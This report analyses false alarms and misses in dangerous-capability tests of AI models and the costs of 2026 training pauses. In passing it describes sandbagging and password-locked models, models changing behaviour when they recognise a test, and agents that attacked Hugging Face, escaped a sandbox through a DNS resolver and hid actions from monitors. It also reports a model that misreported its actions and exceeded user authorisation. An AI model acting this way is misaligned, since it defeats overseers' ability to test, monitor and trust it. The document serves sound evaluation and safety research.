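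*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a hacking test on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of a common type of software flaw. With better tools, the same model exploited 71% on its first attempt. A developer that relied on the first result would have badly underestimated the model's hacking ability.

Elicitation can also give models too much help. In some runs, McFadyen and colleagues told models whether each answer was right and let them try again. On the expert-knowledge test, resubmitting answers added about 25 points with this feedback and 9 without it. If an attacker would have no such feedback, the higher score overstates the danger.

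### Leaked items and models that recognise a test

Leaked test material raises scores. The model may have seen the answers in training, or it may find them online during the test. Dong and colleagues describe both kinds of leak, and Epoch AI says that testers have to keep updating the list of websites they block. Neither estimates the size of the effect, but in the worked example, about 22 leaked items out of 200, all answered correctly, would raise the expected score from 55% to 60%.

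Recognising a test can raise or lower a model's score. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) studied Qwen3-32B, an open model whose reasoning often mentioned being tested. When it thought the user was testing its abilities, it complied with requests 24 to 46 points more often than when it thought the user was testing its boundaries. A model that refuses tasks because it suspects a safety test will look less capable than it is.

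A model's score on a test of behaviour can change substantially when the model is more aware of being tested. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers altered the internal activity of one open model to increase this awareness, and its self-preservation score fell from 56.7% to 39.9%. The same change might have little effect on a test of skill.

A model's written reasoning is a poor guide to whether it has recognised a test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found internal signals that separated test prompts from ordinary ones in all six open models they examined, but at least 93.9% of each model's responses showed no sign of awareness. The signals also barely predicted which responses would mention a test. GPT-6 Astra mentioned being tested much more often than its predecessor, according to the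 news site Transformer, and the outside evaluator Apollo Research gave its own results less weight for that reason.

A model could also fail on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes an exercise in which one team trained models to hide abilities unless given a password, and another team tried to work out which models were underperforming. Sandbagging on a dangerous-capability test lowers the score, so a developer could release the model with too few safeguards.

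### Small human trials

In studies of how much a model helps people, each participant counts as an item, and recruiting hundreds of them is hard. In small samples, random error can exaggerate or hide the model's effect. Suppose 20 people work with a model and 20 without it, and the model has no effect, so that 30% of each group would succeed on average. The group with the model would still have at least three more successes about one time in five.

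Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial was much larger, but its main comparison still rested on nine successes, four with AI and five without. One more success in the AI group would have raised its success rate by 1.3 points, almost closing the gap. Bowyer and colleagues' warning about standard formulas and small samples applies here too. Trials can also be systematically wrong, because volunteers may be less skilled or less determined than a real attacker, which would make the model look less useful than it is.

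### Errors that cause misses

Many of the known errors make models look safer than they are. Weak tools, tight time limits, graders that reject valid answers, and sandbagging all lower scores. Leaked test items and lenient graders raise them, and random error can push them either way. Some threshold crossings are still false alarms, but a noisy test does not necessarily produce many of them.

In the worked example, weak elicitation reduces false alarms but causes the test to miss more dangerous models. Suppose poor tools lower every score by 5 points. The harmless model with a true score of 55% then scores 50% on average, and its false-positive rate drops from about 8% to 0.2%. A dangerous model with a true score of 65% averages 60%, so the test misses it about half the time instead of 7% of the time.

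Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, built a mathematical model in which test errors can only underestimate a system's danger. They estimate danger by the most dangerous thing the system does in a test, and they assume that it always fails tests of anything beyond its real ability. If tests are equally sensitive at all levels of danger, the chance of detecting that a system has passed a threshold is 1 − e^(−rd), where r is the sensitivity and d is how far past the threshold the system has gone. When r is 1, a system one unit past the threshold has a 37% chance of going undetected. The model is useful for thinking about late warnings, but it can't be used to estimate how common false alarms are because it assumes they never happen.

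Misses can indirectly lead to false alarms. A developer that knows its scores are too low may lower the trigger level or adopt a rule-out standard, and either change will stop more harmless models. Barnett and Thiergart argue that no test can establish an upper limit on what a model can do, because better tools might always reveal more. Taken literally, this would mean no model could pass a rule-out standard. In practice, developers have to decide how much elicitation is enough, so two developers could reach opposite verdicts on the same model.

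Random error matters mainly for models that score within a few points of the trigger, and a new model may score above that range even if its predecessor scored below it. On Irregular's challenges, the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra was nearly six times the standard error of the difference. Other generations may be closer together, and a model can be near the trigger for part of its training even if the finished version scores far above it. A developer that tests the model repeatedly during training is therefore more likely to test it when its score is close enough to the trigger for chance to decide the result.

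## How repeated testing raises the false-alarm rate

A test with a low false-positive rate can still cause frequent false alarms if a developer runs it often enough. Let a be the false-positive rate of one test, so that a harmless model passes with probability 1 − a. If the errors are independent, the model passes k tests in a row with probability (1 − a)^k, which gives

P(at least one false alarm) = 1 − (1 − a)^k

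Suppose a company checks 12 indicators at 10 points during training, and each check has a 1% false-positive rate. A harmless model would set off an average of 1.2 false alarms over the 120 checks. If the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99^120, or about 70%. If a single alarm can halt the work, most harmless models would trigger an unnecessary pause.

The example probably overstates the problem, because a model early in training is usually far below the trigger. In the earlier test, with 200 items and a trigger at 60%, a model with a true score of 55% at all ten checkpoints would set off the trigger at least once about 55% of the time. If its true score instead rose two points between checkpoints and reached 55% only at the last one, the chance would be about 11%, nearly all of it from the last two checks. The risk of a false alarm therefore depends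 much more on how many checks are made while the model is close to the trigger than on the total number of checks.

### Errors that carry over from one check to the next

The formula also assumes that the errors in different checks are independent. If a developer uses the same 200 exercises each time and they happen to suit the model, they will probably suit it at every checkpoint. Only the part of the error that changes between checks, such as run-to-run randomness, gives a harmless model new chances to trigger a false alarm.

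The table shows how much this matters for the 120 checks, assuming normally distributed errors and a 1% false-positive rate for each check.

| Share of the error variance that carries over | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|
| None | 70% |
| Half, between checks of the same indicator | 56% |
| All, between checks of the same indicator | 11% |
| Half, across all checks of all indicators | 25% |
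| All, across all checks of all indicators | 1% |

The average number of false alarms is 1.2 in every row, but shared errors make them occur in clusters. In the 25% row, a model that triggers at least one false alarm triggers nearly five on average. A company might be able to investigate those five together, whereas five unrelated alarms could cause five pauses.

AI evaluations show the same effect. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models answering the same 400 questions and compared all six pairs, with a 5% error rate for each comparison. At least one comparison showed a false difference in 19% of the simulations. The rate would have been 26% if the comparisons had been independent, but it was lower because the pairs had models in common.

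Repeated tests on accumulating data also overlap, because each test includes the earlier data. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, calculated the chance of a false positive when doctors repeatedly apply a 5% test to all their results so far. The chance is 19% with ten tests, compared with 40% if the ten tests were independent. It rises to 37% with a hundred tests and approaches 100% if testing continues indefinitely.

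In *Rank Confidence Sequences*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) found a similar problem in AI leaderboards. They simulated six equally accurate models and checked the ranking 200 times as results came in. Standard methods with a nominal 5% error rate produced at least one false statement in 30% to 51% of runs, although their error rate was under 4% when they were used only once.

A developer can directly measure the part of the error that varies from one test to the next. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) proposes a "null test" in which testers sample the same unchanged model twice and compare the results, so any difference must be noise. Repeating all 12 indicators on an unchanged model would show how much they move together, without assuming they are independent. It would not reveal error from a poor choice of test items, because that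 error is the same both times.

### Dividing up an error allowance

The simplest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*. The developer chooses an acceptable overall chance of a false alarm and divides it by the number of checks. For a 5% chance over 120 checks, each check can have a false-alarm chance of about 0.042%. The chance of at least one false alarm can't exceed the sum of the chances for each check, so it stays at or below 5% however the errors are related. If the errors tend to occur together, the overall chance is well below 5% and the correction is stricter than it needs to be.

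The Šidák correction uses the formula for independent tests to calculate the false-alarm rate allowed per check, which comes to 0.043%, slightly more than the Bonferroni correction allows. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) describes a monitoring system that can use the Šidák correction across several detectors, but warns that it may not be valid if their errors are related. The Bonferroni correction would still be valid in that case.

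In Mandujano Reyes's simulation, the Bonferroni correction cut the false-positive rate from 19% to 4%. On real scores from six open models, five of the 15 pairwise differences looked significant before the correction and three did after it.

The false-alarm allowance does not have to be divided equally among the looks. *Statistical considerations for stopping systemic lupus erythematosus clinical trials earlier* compares a 5% allowance to $5 in a bank account, of which a trial might spend $1 at each interim look and $2 at the end. When the looks share data, their significance levels can add up to more than the total allowance. Pocock showed that ten looks at accumulating data can each use a level of about 1.06% and keep the total at 5%, whereas the Bonferroni correction would allow only 0.5% per look.

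Pocock's scheme requires the number of looks in advance. A *spending function*, introduced by the statisticians Lan and DeMets, instead fixes how much of the allowance a trial may have used by the time it has collected a share t of its data. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* gives a version close to Pocock's:

spent(t) = α × ln(1 + (e − 1)t)

With α at 5%, this spending function uses 3.1 of the 5 percentage points by the halfway mark, while a version based on the O'Brien–Fleming design uses only about 0.6. The O'Brien–Fleming version makes early stopping very hard but leaves the final test almost as sensitive as an uncorrected one.

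These methods suit a long human trial, in which researchers add volunteers and look at the results every few months. They suit training less well because each checkpoint is a different model, so the developer can't simply pool data across checkpoints. It can still save most of the allowance for checkpoints where it expects the model to be near the limit.

### Tests without a fixed length

In Abraham Wald's *sequential probability ratio test* (1945), the tester calculates after every item how likely the results so far would be if the model were dangerous and if it were harmless. The tester stops once the ratio of these two likelihoods is high or low enough.

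*What is a Sequential Sampling Plan?*, from the US standards agency NIST, gives a factory example that is easily adapted to AI testing. Suppose a harmless model solves 1% of a set of dangerous tasks and a dangerous model solves 10%. The tester accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of a miss. The tester clears the model if it fails the first 24 tasks, raises the alarm if it solves two of the first 15, and otherwise continues testing. The corresponding fixed-length test needs 52 tasks.

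A model that solves about 4% of the tasks can keep the test going for a long time. *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* suggests that this is why Wald's test never became common in medical trials. NIST's rule of thumb is to stop at three times the fixed length, which is 156 tasks here.

Someone who monitors a model in use may never want to stop. *Anytime-valid* tests limit the chance of a false alarm over the whole period, however often anyone looks, and betting explains how they work:

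1. The tester starts with $1 and bets against the claim that harmful events make up at most 1% of observations.
2. Each harmful event multiplies the money by 10, and each harmless observation multiplies it by about 0.91.
3. If the claim is true, the bets are fair or unfavourable, so the money does not grow on average.
4. By a result called Ville's inequality, the chance that the money ever reaches $20 is then at most 1 in 20.

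An alarm set at $20 therefore has a false-alarm rate of no more than 5%, however long monitoring continues. Two harmful events in the first 18 observations would trigger it. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) applies a more elaborate version of this method to AI agents and proves that the observations need not be independent, as long as the chance of a harmful event, given everything that has happened before, never exceeds the agreed rate.

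Khosravi and Huo's betting test produced a false statement in 1.6% of runs, while the standard methods erred in 30% to 51% of the same runs. The test lost little sensitivity at a planned look halfway through the data, though standard methods could establish more at an early planned look. Their method also averages the money from several bets, and the average stays valid however the bets are related. A developer with 12 indicators could sound the alarm when the average reached $20. But if the other 11 bets had lost nearly everything, the remaining one would have to reach about $240 to trigger the alarm, so adding indicators still makes each one less sensitive.

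### Control charts

Factories usually accept false alarms and try to space them out. A standard control chart signals when a measurement is more than three standard errors ("three sigma") above or below its normal value. In a stable process with normally distributed errors, about 0.27% of measurements fall outside these limits by chance, so the *average run length* between false alarms is 1/0.0027, or about 370 checks. At 120 checks per model, that would mean about one false alarm for every three harmless models.

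The statistician Thomas Bzik (2024) gives the example of a machine that takes a measurement every four minutes. It makes 360 checks and produces nearly one false alarm a day. Bzik advises widening the limits until the number of false alarms is manageable, but never putting them near a known point of failure.

A *CUSUM* chart, short for cumulative sum, picks up small changes faster. It adds up how far each measurement exceeds the normal value, minus a small allowance, and goes back to zero whenever the total would turn negative. It signals when the total passes a limit, often four or five standard errors. NIST's figures allow a comparison of charts that react only to high values:

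| Chart | Average checks between false alarms | Average checks to catch a rise of one standard error | Average checks to catch a rise of three standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-sigma limit | 741 | 44 | 2.0 |
| CUSUM, limit 4 | 336 | 8.4 | 2.2 |
| CUSUM, limit 5 | 930 | 10.4 | 2.6 |

With a limit of 5, the CUSUM chart has fewer false alarms than the three-sigma chart and detects the small rise about four times as fast. It is slightly slower to detect the large rise.

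These charts need a stable normal value, which a model in training does not have, so they are better suited to a finished model whose behaviour should stay the same. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) recommends treating the monitoring of deployed models as a search for the moment when behaviour changes. But a chart with a finite average run length will eventually give a false alarm. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) sets the stricter goal of limiting the chance that a false alarm ever happens.

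Even a finished model may lack a stable baseline. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes attempts to detect a decline in models' reasoning as conversations grow longer. In one replay, with the overall false-alarm rate held at 5%, the best monitor detected 6.7% of the changes, barely more than chance. The decline began with the first turn, before a monitor could establish a baseline.

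Monitors tuned on one model also worked badly on others. Researchers tuned CUSUM and threshold rules on GPT-4o-mini and applied them unchanged to two other models. On the first, CUSUM caught 6 of 18 declining conversations, while the threshold rule caught 11 but raised false alarms in 6 of 12 stable conversations. On the second, CUSUM caught 1 of 18 declining conversations, while the threshold rule caught 16 but raised false alarms in 3 of 12 stable ones.

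### Setting the trigger from complete runs

A developer with plenty of past data can avoid these formulas. It finds the worst score in each of many complete runs that turned out fine, then sets the trigger so that only 5% of those runs would have crossed it. This accounts for both the repeated checks and the correlations between their results.

*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) used this approach to spot AI agents that were going to fail at a task. On one set of questions, the limit for false alarms was 40% of successful runs. The raw warning scores caught 84% of failures but wrongly flagged 60% of successful runs. Calibrating the trigger on complete runs cut false alarms to 12% but caught only 36% of failures. Also combining the evidence from successive steps caught 78% of failures, with 31% false alarms.

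A simpler design, a single calibrated threshold, may be enough. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, found that it performed about as well as E-valuator on mathematical reasoning and harmful conversations, and usually raised the alarm earlier. A developer can also calibrate the threshold on unsafe runs, which limits misses instead of false alarms.

With its usual settings, Sadhuka and colleagues' method needs at least 116 successful runs to guarantee a 5% false-alarm rate. A company can easily collect that many conversations or agent tasks, but not that many full training runs of advanced models that it knows to be harmless.

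### The price in missed detections

Suppose a developer considers 50% the highest safe true score on a 200-item test. To give a model exactly at that limit a 1% chance of triggering a pause on a single check, the developer must set the trigger 2.33 standard errors above the limit, at about 58%. To limit the overall chance to 5% over 120 checks, the developer must set the trigger 3.34 standard errors above the limit, at about 62%.

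If a dangerous model's true score is about 61%, which is three standard errors over the limit, the 1% test catches it about 75% of the time, but the corrected test catches it only about 37% of the time.

Repeated testing also helps catch dangerous models. If errors are independent from one check to the next, three corrected checks have about a 75% chance of catching this model at least once. During training, the correction therefore mostly delays detection. It is most harmful at the last check before release, when there may be no later check to catch the model. Lengthening the test from 200 items to about 360 would restore the lost sensitivity, so that a single corrected test would again catch the model 75% of the time.

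A developer could instead merge its 12 indicators into a single score, which leaves fewer checks to correct for, but that score could miss a model that is dangerous in only one way. Kaplan trained models on harmful advice and found that they became more likely to act in their own interest and comply with harmful requests. An average across all the questions would not have shown this change.

### Whether to correct safety tests

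Medical researchers correct for repeated testing to avoid approving useless drugs. In a safety test, missing a dangerous model may be much worse than a false alarm, and a test that catches 37% of dangerous models would be hard to defend. Correction also makes every indicator less sensitive each time another is added, which gives companies an incentive to raise all their trigger thresholds by adding irrelevant tests.

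There is also no obvious set of checks to divide the false-alarm allowance over, and the choice changes the trigger level. Correcting over the 12 indicators at a single checkpoint would leave 0.42% for each check, while correcting over the whole training run leaves 0.042%. A company that trained five models a year and corrected over all of them would have 0.008% for each check.

Some statisticians would not correct for repeated looks at the data. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) sets out the Bayesian view that the strength of evidence depends on the data and the tester's prior beliefs, not on why the tester stopped. This is a reasonable way to judge how dangerous a model is if the prior beliefs are sensible and the model's behaviour stays stable during the test. However, a hard trigger that compares each score with a fixed number will still trip more often when the company tests more often.

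Correcting for repeated testing is most justified when any single trip halts training, because the risk of a spurious pause is then the combined false-alarm rate of all 120 checks, which can be high even if each check's rate is low. If the first trip only leads to a better test, it is better to leave the first test sensitive. In either case, the developer should decide how many spurious pauses it can tolerate and how dangerous a model must be before the tests have to catch it, then work out how long the tests must be. If it can't run tests that long, it has to accept either more spurious pauses or weaker detection. Raising the trigger threshold reduces spurious pauses but makes the tests miss more dangerous models, which is easy to overlook.

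Under a rule-out standard, a model usually has to pass every test. A harmless model with a 95% chance of passing each of 12 independent tests has only a 54% chance of passing them all. Adding tests in new areas therefore raises the false-alarm rate, but it does not make a dangerous model more likely to be missed unless the developer relaxes the individual tests to compensate. A model that is dangerous at hacking, for example, still has to pass the hacking test.

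### Retesting until the model passes

Repeated testing can also cause the opposite error, a missed dangerous model, if a company retests only after an alarm and carries on as soon as the model passes. Take the dangerous model that a test with a 1% false-alarm rate catches 75% of the time. It gets through 44% of the time with one retest allowed, and 76% of the time with up to four.

The company's records would also be misleading, because an alarm followed by a pass looks like a false alarm. A quarter of the real alarms for this model would look false after one retest, and 68% would look false after up to four retests. Anyone who later used those records to judge the trigger would think it much noisier than it was.

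A single pass is weak grounds for dismissing an alarm. If the errors are independent, the dangerous model produces an alarm followed by a pass 18.75% of the time, compared with 0.99% for a harmless model at the limit, so this pair of results is still about 19 times as likely with the dangerous model as with the harmless one. How worried the company should be also depends on how common dangerous models are.

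Combining the results is much better. If the company always runs the test twice and averages the scores, it can keep the false-positive rate at 1% and catch the dangerous model about 97% of the time. If it instead clears the model as soon as it passes either test, it catches the dangerous model 56% of the time.

Selection is often less deliberate. Khosravi and Huo note that, to save money, testers cut an evaluation short when the ranking seems clear and extend it when two models seem close. An anytime-valid test can tolerate this, but only if the testers keep all the results. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, corrects across every comparison, including those a user might prefer not to report. A safety policy could likewise require the company to count every run, fix the number of retests in advance, and retest narrow passes as well as narrow failures.

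Retesting after an alarm is reasonable when the new test is better than the old one, as it was when OpenAI rebuilt ExploitBench to check Astra's perfect score.

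## What a pause costs an AI developer

In the earlier example, a developer that checked 12 indicators ten times during training could expect an average of 1.2 false alarms per harmless model. If every false alarm stopped training for two weeks, the developer would lose about 17 days per model. The cost of those days depends on what stops and whether the developer can use its chips and staff for other work.

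### Who bears the cost

Idle computing capacity is the easiest cost to calculate. Suppose a developer trains on 100,000 chips that cost it $2 an hour each, whether or not it uses them. Leaving them all idle for two weeks wastes about $67 million. But the developer can usually move chips to smaller training runs or to serving customers. If it finds useful work for 80% of them, the waste falls to about $13 million.

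A developer still pays its staff during a pause, and most of them keep working. Engineers who would have been building the next model look for the cause of the alarm instead. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* that the company had moved 25% of its production engineers to securing its own systems. That was a general security drive, not a response to one pause, but those engineers had to put other work aside. Halting internal use of models disrupts staff more, because so much of their work now goes through AI agents. Brockman said that when an engineer's agents aren't working, that time is lost.

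A pause in training delays the extra revenue from the next model, while sales of existing models continue. OpenAI's revenue was running at about $40 billion a year in August 2026, according to 爱范儿's *OpenAI 的中场战事* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TIME magazine cover story. If a new model raised that by 10%, a two-week delay would cost about $150 million in sales. The lost profit would be smaller, because serving customers is expensive. Epoch AI's *Can AI companies become profitable* estimates that OpenAI took in $6 billion from August to December 2025, while GPT-5 was its main model, and spent $4 billion on the computing needed to run its models.

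A broad pause can stop safety research, because researchers who study how a model misbehaves need to run that model, often on the same machines as their colleagues. The pause can delay the work that would make it safe to restart.

A pause in release makes users wait longer for the new model, and some may need it for protection. Brockman argued that when developers tightly restrict access to models with strong hacking abilities, people who defend computer systems have less time to find and fix flaws. A pause in release has the same effect. A pause that included existing products would affect far more people. Brockman said that about 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about their health.

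Rivals may benefit from all this, and the loss of ground to them is the hardest cost to measure.

### Scope, length and lasting costs

Leaving aside lost sales and lost ground, a rough formula for the developer's own cost is:

C = F + s × c × d + m × T

F is the one-off cost of investigating the alarm and restarting. The middle term covers the pause itself, where c is the daily cost of the developer's computing capacity, s is the share that stands idle, and d is the length of the pause in days. The last term covers any new safeguards kept after the pause, which cost m a day for T days.

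With the same 100,000 chips, c is $4.8 million a day. The table leaves out F.

| What happens | Cost |
|---|---|
| All chips idle for one day | $4.8 million |
| All chips idle for two weeks | $67 million |
| A fifth of the chips idle for two weeks | $13 million |
| A fifth of the chips idle for three months | $86 million |
| New monitoring for a year | $175 million |

A narrow pause can cost more than a broad one if it lasts longer. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued for giving a developer enough time to meet a safety standard rather than imposing a fixed delay. That makes sense for safety, but the pause may be impossible to budget for because nobody knows at the start how long it will last.

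The monitoring row uses OpenAI's August 2026 estimate that its new monitoring system takes computing power equal to roughly 20% of the *inference* (running a model to produce output) it monitors. If half of the developer's capacity goes to monitored inference, as assumed in the table, then over 140 days the monitoring uses as much computing power as the developer would lose by leaving every chip idle for two weeks.

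The 20% applies only to the computing that the system monitors. This includes reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools, plus all use of Astra with tools. OpenAI did not tell The Next Web what share of its total computing this represents, but it did say it would not pass the expense on to customers. A developer could adopt such monitoring without ever pausing, and might not keep it after a false alarm, so at most part of the expense is due to the pause.

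A pause can also delay work after it ends. If training starts again two weeks later, every later model may arrive two weeks late too. Some delays grow because a team that misses a slot has to wait for the next one. Brockman recalled that at the payments company Stripe, connecting to the credit card networks one day late would have meant waiting another month. A developer that has booked a large block of chips for a fixed period could face the same problem.

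### OpenAI's pauses from July to October 2026

OpenAI made the first stop after discovering on 20 July that its agents were attacking Hugging Face. It stopped running its most advanced models in its research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. OpenAI says it restored a limited, more secure way of executing code "fairly quickly" and then reviewed each piece of work separately. Some work resumed under the new controls, and some needed further changes.

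OpenAI did not give a cost for this halt. Experts told Fortune that the computing OpenAI used to investigate the attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. This estimate is part of F in the formula and does not include the cost of the delay.

The second stop was a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the newest models that OpenAI intended to release. It began in late July, and OpenAI announced it on 18 August, according to *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026). OpenAI used the time to attack its own research systems to find weaknesses, strengthen those systems and extend its monitoring. Smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued.

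OpenAI said it slowed down because of the Hugging Face attack and early evidence about Astra's hacking ability. The Astra evidence led to OpenAI's 7 August announcement, so if Kahn's date is right, the attack is more likely to have prompted the pause.

OpenAI described this period as bringing "great cost and delays to frontier research". It attributed the cost and delays to meeting new security standards, rather than to the two-week pause itself. That work took a lot of engineering and continued after the pause ended.

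The third stop was still in force on 18 August. OpenAI was holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it used smaller runs to test its safeguards and gather evidence that the models behaved as intended. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the paused Astra jobs and other research on hacking were also still waiting. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the new environments first, which reduced one of the drawbacks of pausing. It gave no separate cost for the delayed run. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) covers the restart in October but does not mention this run, so it is unclear how long the hold lasted.

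The fourth stop followed an incident on 20 September and lasted until training resumed on 1 October. OpenAI was testing an agent on an information-search task without internet access. The agent found that it could reach a DNS resolver, a service that translates web addresses into numerical ones, and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and, according to a staff member whom Kahn quotes, stopped "all inference" with them as well. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* confirms that internal use had stopped along with reinforcement learning. This halt was broader than the one in August, although it presumably didn't affect work on weaker models.

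OpenAI can't have halted all inference for the whole period, because before restarting it had teams of AI agents try to break out of the new test environments. *Securing our frontier model training environment* says that the company used its strongest models for this work. The agents found several previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. Reuters doesn't report how much the pause cost. One lasting drawback is that OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without internet access, which probably makes it harder to train them on tasks that involve the live web.

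OpenAI also delayed a release during this fourth stop, saying on 28 September that it would hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI暂缓新模型发布，安全成为头部厂商核心优先级* (吕, 2026) reports that the model had got worse on two kinds of test. It did not always report its own actions accurately, and it sometimes went beyond what the user had authorised.

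### How far the record applies to false alarms

None of these cases is a documented false alarm. The July and September stops followed real escapes from test environments. Test results led to the extra restrictions on Astra, but further testing supported the alarm. The GPT-6.1 delay is the closest to a pause triggered by a measured indicator, because OpenAI was responding to test results rather than an incident. There is no public evidence that those results were wrong.

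In its August account, OpenAI reports no pause caused by a false alarm. Anthropic's precautions for Claude Opus 4 may have been a response to a false alarm, but they did not include a pause. Short pauses caused by false alarms could happen without anyone outside the company hearing of them. OpenAI expects staff to stop a run if they can't quickly rule out a serious alert, and a company has little reason to announce that a false alarm stopped a run for an afternoon.

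The 2026 cases are therefore evidence about the cost of pausing, but they need adjusting to estimate the cost of a false alarm. After a real escape, the developer has to find and repair the gap and often rebuild the systems around it, whereas after a false alarm there may be nothing to repair. Much of OpenAI's "great cost" was this repair and rebuilding, so a false alarm that caused a pause of the same scope and length would probably have cost less.

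However, OpenAI's managers limited the scope of its pauses. They decided what to stop, let smaller runs continue and restarted jobs one at a time. A hard trigger that halted all training would leave less room for such savings. In the example with 100,000 chips, a two-week pause costs five times as much if the rule leaves every chip idle as it does if managers can keep 80% of them busy.

A pause triggered by a false alarm can still be useful. OpenAI found the Brotli flaw because it spent the September pause attacking its own defences, and a developer could do the same during a mistaken pause. Reuters reports that earlier in the year, outside reviewers from METR and the research group Redwood Research found a way for agents to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitoring. But a developer can pay for security tests at any time, and stopping training by mistake seems very unlikely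 to be the cheapest way to do them.

### The competitive cost

The main objection to pausing alone is that other developers carry on. Axios reports that Anthropic made this argument in February 2026 when it dropped its own commitment to pause. On this view, if one developer stops to put safety measures in place and its rivals do not, the lead passes to companies that may be less careful, so the pause does little to reduce the total risk.

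Six months later, Anthropic was the rival that carried on while OpenAI paused. Anthropic said its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), which also notes that neither company was stopping altogether. Anthropic based its position on a 186-page risk report. Continuing was reasonable if its safeguards were as good as it said, but OpenAI had no way to make Anthropic wait.

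OpenAI was also in a weak position to lose time. In August, Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $65 billion a year, compared with OpenAI's $40 billion. The pauses don't explain that gap, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, blamed on mistakes in product direction and in the early stages of training models, 爱范儿 reports. Those mistakes came before July.

There is only thin evidence that developers lost ground after the pauses. 财闻's *OpenAI推迟模型发布 凸显人工智能安全的竞争成本* (2026), a Chinese news item, presents the GPT-6.1 delay as a sign that safety puts developers at a competitive disadvantage. On the day OpenAI confirmed the delay, Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5.5, which it said was at least 30% faster than its predecessor at the same price. However, GPT-6.1 was not due until October, and Sonnet is Anthropic's mid-range line, so the timing is little help in estimating how many customers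 OpenAI lost. OpenAI's overall sales figures can't show how many people switched because of the delay.

OpenAI's leaders defended the pauses mostly on principle. Altman told a reporter that "getting AI safety right is more important than any company's momentum", as The Next Web reports. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called the idea of racing forward at all costs absurd, in a passage that the blogger Willison (2026) quotes. These statements show that the company was willing to accept losses from the pauses, but not how large those losses were. Both executives had also just had to explain a serious security failure.

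A two-week pause is short compared with delays that developers already accept. Brockman said that preparing infrastructure for new hardware takes many months and sometimes a year. He also agreed with the interviewer's suggestion that a difficult start with new Nvidia hardware had made it harder to release very large models on time. A company that can survive those delays can presumably survive a two-week pause. Astra reached customers less than a month after OpenAI restricted work on it. Altman had said in August that new models would still come out soon and that the pause would affect later ones.

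A pause can set a developer back against its rivals more than an ordinary delay of the same length. Trouble with new hardware may slow several developers at once, whereas a lone pause slows only one. The pause also adds to the developer's ordinary delays. If progress is speeding up, falling two weeks behind a rival leaves a larger gap in ability than it would have before. Progress may be speeding up because companies increasingly use AI to do their research. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports on this at OpenAI.

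Repeated short pauses could also add up to a long delay. A developer that trained five models a year, one after another, and lost 17 days on each would lose 85 days. OpenAI expects to have to "hit pause" again, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, though the company was referring to new problems in general, not to false alarms.

If every leading developer paused together, none would gain on the others. A scheme like Alaga and Schuett's would work this way, but any developer outside it would still gain on its members. Altman wrote that the whole field would have to agree on shared safety standards, but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime" (ABC News, *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack*, 2026).

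Anthropic's objection is much stronger for long pauses than for short ones. If rivals work at a similar pace, a two-week pause shortens a company's lead by about two weeks, while a nine-month pause could put a leading company well behind. The length of an unnecessary pause depends largely on how quickly the developer can show that the alarm was false. OpenAI needed less than four weeks to settle its question about Astra's hacking ability. Anthropic was still unsure about Claude Opus 4 and biological weapons after more than nine months. If it had paused for that long instead of releasing the model with safeguards, its rivals would have had most of a year to catch up.

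## Base rates and when an uncertain alarm justifies a pause

The third premise is that the harm from needless pauses outweighs the rule's benefits. This also depends on how many alarms are real and how much benefit a warranted pause brings.

### How many alarms are real

The *predictive value* of a trigger is the share of its alarms that are real. It depends on the detection rate d (the share of dangerous models that trip the trigger), the false-positive rate a, and the *base rate* b, which is how often the tested models are over the limit. Bayes' rule gives

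P(real | alarm) = bd / (bd + (1 − b)a)

Suppose a developer runs a test with a 90% detection rate and a 5% false-positive rate on 1,000 models. At a base rate of 2%, 20 models are dangerous, and the test flags 18 of them along with 49 of the 980 harmless models. Only 18 of the 67 alarms, or about 27%, are real. At a base rate of 20%, the test flags 180 of the 200 dangerous models and 40 of the 800 harmless ones, so about 82% of alarms are real.

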